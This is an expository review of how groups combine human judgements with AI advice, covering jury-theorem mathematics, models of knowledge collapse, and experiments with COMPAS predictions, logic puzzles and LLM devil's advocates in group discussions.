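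The table also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Suppose half the moles are melanomas and missing one is 12 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The panel should then order a biopsy whenever the odds of melanoma exceed 1 to 12. With the 80 percent AI, this means a biopsy whenever two doctors vote for melanoma, or whenever one doctor and the AI do. The best rule is now very different, although the doctors and the AI are as accurate as before.

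### Four estimates and an AI

Many groups estimate a number instead of voting, and averaging the estimates is the usual way to combine them. Let *T* be the true number, *g* one person's guess and *m* the average of all the guesses. Each person's error splits into two parts:

*g* − *T* = (*g* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*)

Square both sides and take the average over everyone. The cross term, 2(*g* − *m*)(*m* − *T*), averages to zero because the guesses lie above and below their own average by equal amounts in total. That leaves

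average (*g* − *T*)² = average (*g* − *m*)² + (*m* − *T*)²

or, rearranged, the crowd's squared error = the average individual squared error − the variance of the guesses. Advice can therefore make individuals more accurate and the crowd less accurate, if it reduces the variance by more than it reduces the individual errors.

Suppose four people guess 80, 95, 120 and 125 when the truth is 100. An AI gives them its estimate, and all four move their guesses halfway towards it.

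| | Before advice | AI estimate of 110 | AI estimate of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80, 95, 120, 125 | 95, 102.5, 115, 117.5 | 86, 93.5, 106, 108.5 |
| Crowd's average | 105 | 107.5 | 98.5 |
| Average individual squared error | 362.5 | 140.6 | 86.6 |
| Variance of the guesses | 337.5 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Crowd's squared error | 25 | 56.25 | 2.25 |

With the estimate of 110, all four people end up closer to the truth, but the crowd's squared error more than doubles. With the estimate of 92, the second person gets worse (from 5 to 6.5 too low), but the crowd gets much closer to the truth. The variance of the four people's estimates falls by the same amount both times. The crowd was already 5 too high, so the AI's high estimate moved it further from the truth and the low one moved it closer. An estimate of 86 would also have helped this crowd and an estimate of 106 would have harmed it,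 although 106 is much closer to the truth.

Nobody knows beforehand whether the AI's estimate will be too high or too low, so a sensible rule has to work on average. Suppose that each person's errors average out to zero over many cases, that all errors are independent, and that the AI is exactly as accurate as one person. A person working alone should then move halfway to the AI's estimate. But the average of four people's estimates has a quarter of one person's expected squared error, so a crowd of four should move only a fifth of the way, which cuts its expected squared error from 25 to 20 percent of one person's. If all four move halfway, the crowd's expected squared error rises to 31 percent of one person's.

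Long before AI advice was common, research on human crowds found that seeing other people's predictions can reduce the diversity of opinion and make the combined prediction worse, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) recounts. A single AI system that many forecasters consult can have the same effect, even if they never see one another's work.

### Condorcet's jury theorem with a shared adviser

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics behind the voting example in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then adding voters (keeping the number odd) makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches certainty. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the votes to tosses of a coin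 biased towards the truth.

A secret ballot is not enough to make votes independent in the required sense. According to the encyclopedia, voters who never influence one another may still share misleading evidence, a way of thinking, or a hot and noisy room. These common causes lead voters to make the same mistakes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies another source of dependence, the opinion leader, and a shared AI adviser can act as one.

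To see how much damage this can do, suppose our doctors side with the AI, which is 80 percent accurate, in a random half of their disagreements with it. Each doctor's accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent.

| Number of doctors | Majority right without the AI | Majority right with the shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 81.2% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80.0% |

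Each doctor is right 85 percent of the time when the AI is right, but only 35 percent of the time when it is wrong. The majority of a large group is therefore almost certain to be right in the first case and wrong in the second. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the AI's own 80 percent, and the hundredth doctor adds practically nothing. The correlation that causes this is quite small, at 0.21 between any two doctors.

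The doctors' errors are independent within the cases where the AI is right and within those where it is wrong, but the encyclopedia explains that treating the two kinds of case separately generally does not rescue the theorem. The theorem requires voters to be right more often than not under every condition. To make independence plausible, we have to hold all the common causes fixed, including the misleading ones, and under misleading conditions most voters are usually wrong. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, makes a related argument about courts: jurors' votes depend on a shared body of evidence, so they are not independent given only the defendant's guilt or innocence. If that evidence misleads all the jurors, adding more of them cannot correct the error.

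Agreement among the doctors also becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Without the AI, our five doctors are unanimous in 17 percent of cases and right in 98.6 percent of those. With it, they are unanimous in 38 percent of cases and right in 93.9 percent of those. Someone who knew that each doctor was now right 75 percent of the time, and assumed that they judged independently, would expect their unanimous verdicts to be right 99.6 percent of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026), which is mainly about how often advisers visibly disagree, cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often made this mistake of treating correlated signals as independent.

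The 88.1 percent rule is therefore harder to apply than it seems. The secretary needs the doctors' first answers, recorded before they see the AI's. If the secretary adds the AI's vote to votes it has already influenced, the panel counts the same advice more than once. The secretary also needs to know the AI's accuracy on the moles that split the doctors three to two, the only cases where its vote matters. That accuracy may be lower than its average, and if those moles are hard for the AI for the same reasons they are hard for people, its vote may help little.

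### Models in which useful advice leaves the group worse informed

In the voting example, the panel could avoid the harm by collecting votes before showing the advice. In several models from 2026, groups cannot do this as easily because people learn from one another's decisions or build up knowledge over time.

Lu and colleagues model people who judge, one after another, whether a news story is true. Each person has a private impression and sees the platform's AI label and the verdicts of earlier people, but not their impressions. Lu and colleagues assume that everyone knows how accurate the label and the impressions are, weighs them by Bayes' rule, and wants only to get their own verdict right. They also assume that the impressions and the label err independently.

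If the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression, the first person follows its label regardless of their own impression. The second person learns nothing new from that verdict and also follows the label, as does everyone after them, so a thousand identical verdicts contain only one piece of evidence, the label itself.

When each impression is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the crowd is right 80 percent of the time. If people instead gave the label less weight than their own impressions, early verdicts would reveal what people privately thought, and later people could learn from them. The crowd would then settle on the truth for 88.6 percent of the stories that the AI got right and 62.0 percent of those it got wrong, or 83.3 percent overall. Lu and colleagues calculate that following the AI from the start is better for the crowd only if the AI is right more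 than about 84.5 percent of the time. When the AI's accuracy is between 70 and 84.5 percent, each person's best choice at the time leaves the crowd less accurate than it could be.

Without AI, this crowd would settle on the truth only about 75 percent of the time (if people who are exactly undecided toss a coin), because people also copy one another. The 80 percent AI therefore helps, but less than it would if the crowd used it more cautiously.

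Lu and colleagues then fitted the model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people each. On average, participants gave the AI about half the weight they gave their own impression, so their verdicts still contained some independent evidence. But that evidence was hardly worth preserving, because people's own impressions were right only about 51.5 percent of the time, while the AI was right 75 percent of the time. When people's impressions are that inaccurate, the crowd should follow any AI that is right more than 53 percent of the time, according to the model's formula.

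*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, examines what people stop learning when they rely on AI. A dermatologist who works through a difficult case learns about the patient, and also something about skin disease that colleagues can use later. The economists assume that the same effort always produces both kinds of knowledge, and that each person's contribution to the shared kind is too small to affect how hard they work. In their model, the AI gives advice about the individual case but adds nothing to shared knowledge. Shared knowledge gradually goes out of date, and knowledge of the individual case is worthless without it.

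Under these assumptions, better AI advice leads each person to make less effort, and each is better off at the time. But shared knowledge falls, so later decision-makers inherit less of it. As the AI becomes more accurate, long-run welfare can rise at first but eventually falls. If a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4 percent, then above a certain level of AI accuracy shared knowledge eventually disappears, however much people had to begin with. Acemoglu and colleagues find that pooling human knowledge more effectively always helps, and that deliberately making the AI's advice less precise can also help.

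This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its most dramatic result depends on strong assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and that the model excludes AI-generated general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider an extension in which AI produces some general knowledge, and there the collapse is no longer total. The critique also mentions a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The decline fits the mechanism, but programmers may post less without knowing less. The more modest claim, that people who think only of their own cases will contribute too little to shared knowledge, does not depend on a collapse.

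Two other models reach similar conclusions more directly. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), individuals value keeping the ability to handle unfamiliar problems less than society does, so they use more AI than is best for everyone. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats a population's ability to check AI output as a public good and adds competitive pressure, with each person continuing to use AI heavily to avoid falling behind others who do. Both models are useful for stating the problem, but they assume a gap between private and social interests, so they can't be evidence of how large it is.

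Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also studied AI that learns from the people it advises, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), written with Lin and others. They start from a standard model in which people repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of other people's. They divide the population into a majority and a minority, each listening mostly to its own members. If the majority is twice as large and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups, the majority has 76 percent of the influence on the final consensus but only 67 percent of the information.

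An AI that trains on everyone's current beliefs can feed this distortion back to them. In this example, the AI always makes the consensus worse if more than 80 percent of the training weight goes to the majority's beliefs. Giving extra weight to the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. The main theorem is that when the AI updates too quickly, practically no choice of training weights improves the consensus for every network and pattern of use the paper considers. So nobody can guarantee an improvement without knowing the network, but the theorem does not show that the AI will do harm. The model also fixes how much people rely on the AI instead of letting them choose, so it does not show that following the AI is sensible for each person.

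In their model, Acemoglu and colleagues get better results from several local AI systems, each trained on the people who know about one topic. The local systems always improve on having no AI, and replacing them with a single global system worsens results on at least one topic. However, the model gives the local systems a large advantage by assuming that each trains on the right people and that those people rely on it more than others do.

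These models imply that the dermatologists should judge a rule partly by its effect on later cases. Always following the AI might be best for this week's 200 moles but a poor rule for the next ten years, if the doctors gradually lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong. The size of this effect can't be derived from the models and has to be measured.

### Reasons and accountability

A court that convicted people because a 99 percent accurate AI classified them as guilty would rarely make a mistake. Many people would still think it wronged the defendants, including the guilty ones, if nobody could explain the verdict or take responsibility for it. If they are right, a definition of appropriate reliance based on accuracy is too narrow.

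The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the aim of jury theorems as reaching correct decisions, not respecting people's right to take part or making decisions legitimate. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind the theorems. There may be no such option when a hospital decides whether to spend its money on moles or on rashes. In that case, the definition needs some other account of what makes a decision valuable.

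The definition already covers part of the objection. Doctors who have to write down their reasons may notice that a photograph was blurred, and a patient who receives those reasons can ask for a second opinion. Such reasons make decisions more accurate over time, so they count towards the value of a rule.

But a defendant may be owed reasons even if those reasons never change a verdict. That obligation is better treated as a limit on which rules are feasible than as another disadvantage that a sufficiently accurate AI could outweigh. Under this limit, a court may not use a rule that leaves nobody able to explain the decision. The group should then choose the most accurate remaining rule, and the definition shows how much accuracy the group loses because of the limit.

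The accuracy a group loses by keeping people in charge varies greatly with how it makes decisions. Suppose our five doctors have an AI that is right 99 percent of the time. If they decide by their own majority, they will make 153 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than if they always followed the AI. If they follow it except when all five disagree with it, they will make less than one more. The second rule seems to keep people in charge with little loss of accuracy.

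However, it gives them less control than it seems to. The doctors would overrule the AI in only about 4 of the 1,000 cases, and they would be right in fewer than half of those. In another 166, the panel would announce a decision that most of its members had voted against, and the only honest reason they could give would be that the AI is usually right. That may be reason enough for a biopsy, but it is much harder to accept as a reason for sending someone to prison.

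## Experiments that compare groups with individuals

In the voting example, the panel of five doctors should have sided with the AI less often than a doctor working alone. Real groups settle on an answer by talking, including about what the AI recommended, rather than by having a secretary weigh their votes. A few experimenters have given the same AI advice to groups and to people working alone. Groups followed wrong advice more often than individuals did in one experiment, and less often in another.

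### Pairs and outside advice

Research on human advice suggests that groups should be harder to sway than individuals. In 2012, the psychologists Minson and Mueller found that pairs gave another person's estimate less weight than individuals did, and concluded that groups are too closed to advice. Others replied that a pair's estimate already contains two opinions, so a pair should give one more opinion a third of the weight, where an individual should give it half. Minson and Mueller answered that this holds only if the pair's two opinions are independent, and that their pairs had talked from the start and had been hardly more accurate than one person.

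*Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2019) reports three more studies meant to settle the dispute, with 303 pairs and 194 individuals in total. In the first, people estimated quantities such as the population of Hamburg, saw someone else's estimates and could then revise their own. Individuals moved 36 percent of the way towards the advice on average and pairs 23 percent, or about two-thirds as far, as they should according to the theory. But on some questions nearly everyone errs in the same direction, so a second opinion corrects little. Pairs discounted the advice on those questions too, moving 27 percent of the way towards it, compared with 39 percent for individuals. They seem to have assumed that they were more accurate than individuals whether or not they were.

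People may treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, asked 48 people, one at a time, about surviving in the wilderness. Half thought their assistant was a chatbot and half thought it was a human researcher, but a researcher sent the messages in both cases, following the same script. When the assistant contradicted an answer, people who thought it was a chatbot changed their answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those who thought it was human. The assistant contradicted right answers as well as wrong ones, so these figures measure how often people complied, not how well they judged the advice. Still, a pair that resists a stranger's estimate might accept a computer's.

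An earlier aviation study, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), compared two-person crews and individuals who used automated aids. The crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction when other information contradicted it, and as likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to flag. Training about these errors reduced the first kind but not the second.

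### Predicting reoffending with a weak algorithm

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on AI advice to groups that discuss their decisions. The AI was COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Many US states have used it, and earlier research had found that it tends to score Black defendants too high.

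The participants were 326 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of these, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. Everyone saw profiles of real defendants from Florida, with details such as age, race, criminal record and current charge, and COMPAS's prediction for each. They predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and earned 40 cents for each right answer. Group members discussed the case in a chatroom, where animal avatars kept them anonymous, and could move on only when they had all chosen the same answer.

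Participants first judged eight practice cases and learned the outcome of each. The average participant got 63.1 percent of these right, and COMPAS got 62.5 percent. The six test cases came from a harder pool of 30, on which COMPAS was right 56.7 percent of the time. In a pilot study, people who judged the same pool without the AI were right 47.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than random guessing.

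Groups made the same decision as COMPAS in 73 percent of cases, and individuals did in 60 percent. When COMPAS was wrong, groups followed it 68 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for individuals. When it was right, groups disagreed with it 24 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for individuals. Under the traditional definition of reliance, groups therefore over-relied more than individuals did and under-relied less.

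The two effects almost cancelled out. Groups gained about 7 percentage points of accuracy by agreeing more often with correct predictions, and lost about 6.5 by agreeing more often with wrong ones. Groups were right in 57.8 percent of cases and individuals in 55.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to show that groups and individuals do equally well. The published test result implies a 95 percent confidence interval in which groups could be anywhere from about 4 points worse to about 9 points better.

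It is also debatable whether the groups made a mistake by siding with COMPAS so often. Someone who knew that unaided people were right 47.5 percent of the time and the algorithm 56.7 percent of the time would have had good reason to lean on it. Always copying COMPAS would have been almost as accurate as the groups were. But the participants had only the practice cases to go by, and there they had done as well as COMPAS. Judged by what they knew beforehand, they had little reason either to prefer its judgement to their own or to avoid it.

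Individuals, but not groups, were less confident when they departed from COMPAS. When they correctly overruled it, group members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 and individuals at 3.81. Of the four confidence comparisons, only this one was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.047).

The groups also seemed fairer in one respect. Individuals were right about 48.4 percent of Black defendants, 14 points fewer than for White defendants. For groups, the gap was only 1.8 points (56.9 against 58.7 percent). It was smaller even though groups agreed more often than individuals with an algorithm that wrongly flagged 44.4 percent of the Black defendants in the pool who did not reoffend and 11.1 percent of the White ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Chiang and colleagues had three main measures of fair decisions, and groups and individuals differed significantly on only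 one (p = 0.028). A standard correction for testing three measures would raise that p-value to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

After learning the outcomes, participants used a pie chart to divide the credit or blame between themselves, the AI and any teammates. For correct decisions, group members gave the AI 96 percent of an equal share of the credit, and individuals gave it 89 percent. Group members took slightly less credit for themselves. For wrong decisions, they blamed the AI about as much as individuals did, so there was no sign that groups used it as a scapegoat.

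Neither groups nor individuals understood COMPAS well. The correlation between the perceived and actual importance of each detail to its predictions was 0.10 for people in groups and 0.05 for individuals. The groups sided with COMPAS more often, but probably not because they understood it better.

### Did discussion make people trust the AI more?

People in groups may have talked one another into trusting COMPAS, and there is some evidence for this in the chat logs. A chatroom bot posted COMPAS's prediction as the first message, and many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Some members repeated the prediction to make sure nobody overlooked it, and others cited it to support their own view. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a member who keeps bringing up the AI's answer may seem to be defending it, which puts pressure on the others to agree.

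But in other groups, members used the AI's recommendation to settle a disagreement. One member wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Another group overruled COMPAS after one person pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. Some groups never mentioned the AI. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups follow the AI when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member has a strong opinion against it.

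Chiang and colleagues did not ask group members for their first judgements on the six main cases, so we can't tell whether discussion changed anyone's mind. People in the pilot, who never saw COMPAS's predictions, agreed with them 42.3 percent of the time. Individuals who did see the predictions agreed with them 60 percent of the time, so the AI very probably influenced them. This doesn't explain why groups agreed with it even more.

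A group can match the AI more often than its members would on their own, even if nobody's trust in it changes. Chiang and colleagues set out to form groups of three, but some people dropped out or became inactive, leaving 49 trios and 43 pairs. Suppose each member sides with the AI 60 percent of the time, as individuals did, and does so independently of the others. Suppose too that trios go with their majority, and pairs that disagree go with the AI. The chance that a group matches the AI is then:

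- for a trio: 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648
- for a pair: 1 − 0.4² = 0.84

Averaged over the 49 trios and 43 pairs, this gives 74 percent, almost exactly what Chiang and colleagues observed. The rule also roughly matches their results for the cases where COMPAS was right and for those where it was wrong.

| | Individuals | Groups, as the rule predicts | Groups, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI | 60% | 74% | 73% |
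| Matched it when it was wrong | 53% | 65% | 68% |
| Departed from it when it was right | 37% | 23% | 24% |

Most of the increase comes from the pairs. If they had settled their disagreements by tossing a coin, the rule would predict only 63 percent agreement.

Some independent evidence suggests that people who disagree find algorithms attractive as advisers. In *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making*, Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi (2025) ran five studies in which consumers chose between a human and an algorithm for recommendations. People were less averse to the algorithm when they were deciding with someone else, apparently because they cared more about neutrality. They were also more likely to use it when the two partners had different goals, and an adviser that seems neutral is an obvious way to break a tie. The studies measured which adviser people chose, not how accurate their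 decisions were.

The calculation shows only that tie-breaking could have produced the result. It assumes that members choose independently, which is unlikely because some cases are clearer than others. Suppose people side with the AI 90 percent of the time on half of the cases and 30 percent on the other half. The average is still 60 percent, but group members now agree with one another more often, so there are fewer ties. Under the rule, groups would then match the AI only 67 percent of the time, and persuasion or something else could explain the remaining 6 points.

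Another of Chiang and colleagues' findings counts against the idea that groups use the AI to break ties. They used people's earlier predictions to estimate how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's judgement, and classed 13 of the groups as diverse and 79 as similar. If groups used the AI to break ties, diverse groups should follow it more often, because their members should disagree more. A group also counted as diverse only if even its two most alike members differed, which is easier for a pair than for a trio, and tie-breaking has most of its effect in pairs. Yet diverse groups matched COMPAS in 60 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for similar groups. Diverse groups were no more accurate, and when two cases differed only in the defendant's race, they tended to rate the Black defendant as less of a risk. Chiang and colleagues warn against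 reading much into this because there were only 13 diverse groups.

Comparing pairs with trios would be a better test. The rule predicts that pairs match the AI 84 percent of the time and trios 65 percent, whereas a general rise in trust should affect both. The published figure of 73 percent combines pairs and trios. The test would still be imperfect, because a trio can also deadlock if one member is undecided, as happened in one of the chats.

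### Logic puzzles with a simulated AI

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, reports a different result from a study of 46 master's students. Cabitza, a co-author, is also one of the researchers behind the "adjunct" AI described earlier, which stays at the edge of the group. The students solved 19 logic puzzles, such as finding the pair of numbers that did not belong. Some worked alone, and others worked in person in teams of four.

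The AI looked like a chatbot, but its answers and explanations were written in advance. It was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles (68.4 percent). The researchers made its first nine answers correct so that the students would trust it before it started making mistakes. They chose its accuracy, and ran the experiment before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the figure doesn't measure how well current systems solve such puzzles.

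Everyone first had a minute to answer each puzzle privately. Individuals then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to choose a final answer. Some teams also saw the AI's answer at this point and discussed it for two minutes. The other teams discussed the puzzle for a minute and gave a joint answer, then saw the AI's answer and took another minute to decide.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 68.4% |
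| Individuals with the AI | 69.1% |
| Teams that discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer | 75.0% |
| Teams that saw the AI's answer before discussing it | 78.9% |

The teams also showed less automation bias, which Natali and colleagues define as abandoning a correct first answer after wrong advice. They found no significant difference in the opposite error, keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. After the experiment, team members reported more trust in the AI than individuals did, even though its wrong advice had misled them less. This is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

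These results rest on very few teams, and the paper is inconsistent about how many there were. The text reports 22 individuals and six teams, which adds up to 46 students. But the statistical tests use 57 answers from teams that saw the AI first and 76 from teams that discussed first, which at 19 puzzles per team makes three teams of the first kind and four of the second. The reported averages of 2.71 women and 1.28 men per team also fit seven teams (19 ÷ 7 and 9 ÷ 7), not six. However, seven teams of four plus 22 individuals would make 50 people rather than 46.

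None of the accuracies in the table differed significantly from the AI's own. Natali and colleagues report no direct test of teams against individuals, but we can estimate the result of one. Across both kinds of team, about 77 percent of final answers were right, nearly 8 percentage points more than for individuals. If every answer were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Answers from the same team are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that.

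The teams' lead could also have come from combining answers. If four people choose independently between two options and each is right 69.1 percent of the time, their majority vote will be right 77 percent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. This is only a rough comparison, because the real puzzles had more than two options and every team member saw the same AI answer. Still, the teams might have done just as well by voting.

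Errors fell more after teams saw the AI's answers than after they talked among themselves, although Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers was the most powerful booster of human performance. In the teams that discussed first, combining the members' private answers, weighted by confidence, produced 38 errors, or 50 percent accuracy. Discussion cut the errors to 32, raising accuracy to 58 percent. After the teams saw the AI's answers, errors fell to 19 and accuracy rose to 75 percent. The last 17-point gain can't all be credited to the AI, because the teams also had another minute to talk, but the experiment gives no reason to think that discussion mattered more.

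Natali and colleagues also describe the AI as a leveller, because the people and teams who did worst before seeing its advice improved the most afterwards. They may be partly right, but some of this pattern would appear even if the advice helped everyone equally, because those who do badly on a first attempt have more room to improve and may have been unlucky.

### Why the two experiments differ

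The experiments by Chiang and colleagues and by Natali and colleagues differed in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Anonymous online workers in twos and threes | Students in teams of four |
| Medium | Text chat | Face to face |
| Task | Predict reoffending | Solve logic puzzles |
| AI accuracy | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| First judgement | None on the main cases | Private answer before seeing the AI's |
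| Over-reliance | Final decision matches wrong advice | Right first answer given up for wrong advice |

The task is probably an important part of the explanation. The puzzles were much more demonstrable, in Laughlin's sense, than the predictions about reoffending, so one student with the right answer could convince three mistaken teammates even when the AI was also wrong. Discussion is likely to protect a group from wrong advice mainly when its members can check the answer.

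The difference in AI accuracy is harder to interpret. The simulated AI was more accurate than COMPAS and began with nine right answers in a row, which should have made everyone more willing to follow it. That might explain higher reliance in the puzzle experiment, but not why teams were misled less often than individuals. The simulated AI's mistakes may also have been easier to catch, because they came with explanations a team could examine.

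Natali and colleagues made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, while Chiang and colleagues showed COMPAS's prediction from the start. People who have already committed to an answer have something to defend in the discussion. Even the teams in Natali's study that saw the AI's answer before their discussion had first answered privately, so their situation differed from that of the groups using COMPAS.

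The timing of advice also seems to matter for teams. In an INSEAD working paper, *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams made better predictions when they received algorithmic advice earlier, because they adopted it more readily. But they also made less effort to work out together what led to which outcomes. In Natali and colleagues' experiment, teams that held their discussion before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to give up right answers for the AI's wrong ones, but more likely to keep wrong answers when the AI was right. The teams that saw the AI's answer first finished 4 points ahead, but they had started 8 points ahead and had twice as long to consider the advice, so their lead is not good evidence that teams should see the AI's answer first.

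Meeting in person may also have made students less willing to rely on the AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers used advice from an AI that was 85 percent accurate, more accurate than any of them. All of them improved, but they improved less when others could see how much they relied on it. A quarter of the workers who would otherwise have beaten the AI's accuracy failed to do so when their reliance was visible. These workers weren't making group decisions, but an online worker with an animal avatar has much less of a reputation to protect than a student who copies the AI in front of classmates.

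The two measures of over-reliance can rank an individual and a group in opposite orders. Suppose each receives ten pieces of wrong advice on yes-or-no questions. The individual starts with five right answers and gives up two of them. The group starts with two right answers and keeps both. By Chiang and colleagues' measure, the group over-relies more, since it matches the wrong advice eight times out of ten and the individual seven. By Natali and colleagues' measure, the individual over-relies more, having given up 40 percent of the right answers while the group gave up none. A group could easily start with fewer right answers on questions that most people get wrong, because majority voting makes common mistakes more common. So the results might not contradict each other.

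### Separating the effect of the group from the effect of the AI

To separate the effect of the AI from the effect of working in a group, an experiment needs to test both individuals and groups, each with and without the AI. Chiang and colleagues did not test groups without COMPAS, so they could not tell whether it made groups more accurate. Individuals with COMPAS did better than people in the pilot (55.3 against 47.5 percent), but discussion alone might have raised or lowered groups' accuracy from 47.5 percent.

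Dataconomy (2025) describes an experiment in which executives privately forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed it in small groups without AI, while others consulted ChatGPT and were not allowed to talk to their peers. The report's headline says the AI made the executives worse at picking stocks, but the experiment can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of not talking to colleagues. A forecast of one share price over one month is also a poor test of anyone's judgement.

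*Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* comes closer to separating the effect of working in a group from the effect of AI help. In this 2025 experiment, people tried to detect machine-written text. Groups did significantly better than individuals, and participants said afterwards that colleagues with different backgrounds noticed patterns they would have missed. Groups given a bot designed to help them deliberate improved slightly more than groups without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit here came from working with other people, though the bot was a different kind of aid from COMPAS, which gives a group an answer.

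Even with all four conditions, researchers would have to decide whether to give each member an AI or let the whole group share one. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares these arrangements in groups choosing between candidates. Groups with a shared AI were best at bringing out information about the strongest candidate, but groups whose members each had their own AI were better at using what they knew to make the right choice.

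## Experiments on the AI's role in the discussion

In the experiments with COMPAS and the logic puzzles, the AI supplied an answer and only the people argued. An AI can also join the discussion, where it can object to others' views, support someone who is outnumbered, hold facts that nobody else has, or vote. Experiments since 2023 have tested all of these roles, and the AI changed how groups talked much more reliably than it changed how well they decided.

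### An AI that argues the other side

A devil's advocate argues against a group's favoured view to test it. This can make groups examine their options more carefully, but people who play the part often argue without conviction and may worry about annoying their colleagues. Because a language model has no friendships in the group to protect, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave it the role in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

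Chiang and colleagues used a task similar to the one in their 2023 experiment. In 120 groups, 350 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each person first made a private prediction, then saw the recommendation of an algorithm called RiskComp. The group discussed the case by text, everyone made a final prediction, and the majority prediction became the group's decision. Chiang and colleagues had trained RiskComp without any Black defendants who had fewer than ten earlier adult offences, so that some test cases would be unlike its training data. RiskComp was right on only 37.5 percent of these cases, which made up a quarter of what each group saw, compared with 62.5 percent of the others.

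In 24 groups, people discussed the cases among themselves. In the others, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 argued either against RiskComp's recommendation or against the majority's first predictions. One version posted three short criticisms at the start and then posted nothing more. The other, interactive version replied whenever someone defended the view it was told to attack.

| Devil's advocate | Groups | Compared with groups that had none |
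|---|---|---|
| Against RiskComp, interactive | 28 | More accurate (p = 0.047) |
| Against RiskComp, opening criticisms only | 28 | Perhaps followed right advice more often (p = 0.062) |
| Against the majority, interactive | 17 | No significant difference |
| Against the majority, opening criticisms only | 23 | No significant difference |

The first result is an improvement in accuracy of 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points at most, although Chiang and colleagues describe it as more appropriate reliance. They compared four versions with the same control group, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.19. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The gain also came mainly from the familiar cases, although a critic should have been most useful on the unfamiliar ones, where RiskComp was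 usually wrong. One possible reason is that the language model had RiskComp's predictions but no information about the data behind them.

The effects on the discussion were clearer. Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. They were the most accurate in the experiment, yet their members rated their own performance the lowest. Members also found their teammates' information less useful, rating it 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate.

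The critic of the majority may have failed because its arguments were weak, or because it made people less confident and less willing to talk. It sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts that weren't in the defendant's profile. One participant told the others, "Let the devil dance by its own." But the interactive version had only 17 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

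### Support for someone who is outnumbered

A devil's advocate might also help by making it easier for a person to disagree. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 Korean participants in 12 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors were to decide whether the junior would receive the last quarter of the full payment, though in the end everyone got the same amount. The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to work with. The seniors' instructions favoured stability and the junior's favoured ambition, so the junior had a reason to disagree, but the seniors' say over the payment was a reason to keep quiet.

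Each group held one discussion without AI and one in which a GPT-4o bot objected to the prevailing view about once every eight messages. Afterwards, members rated their psychological safety (how safe they had felt to speak) and their satisfaction.

| Average rating out of 7 | Juniors, without and with the bot | Seniors, without and with the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67, 4.08 | 5.94, 6.17 |
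| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92, 4.68 | 5.50, 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 4.08, 4.96 | 5.72, 6.19 |

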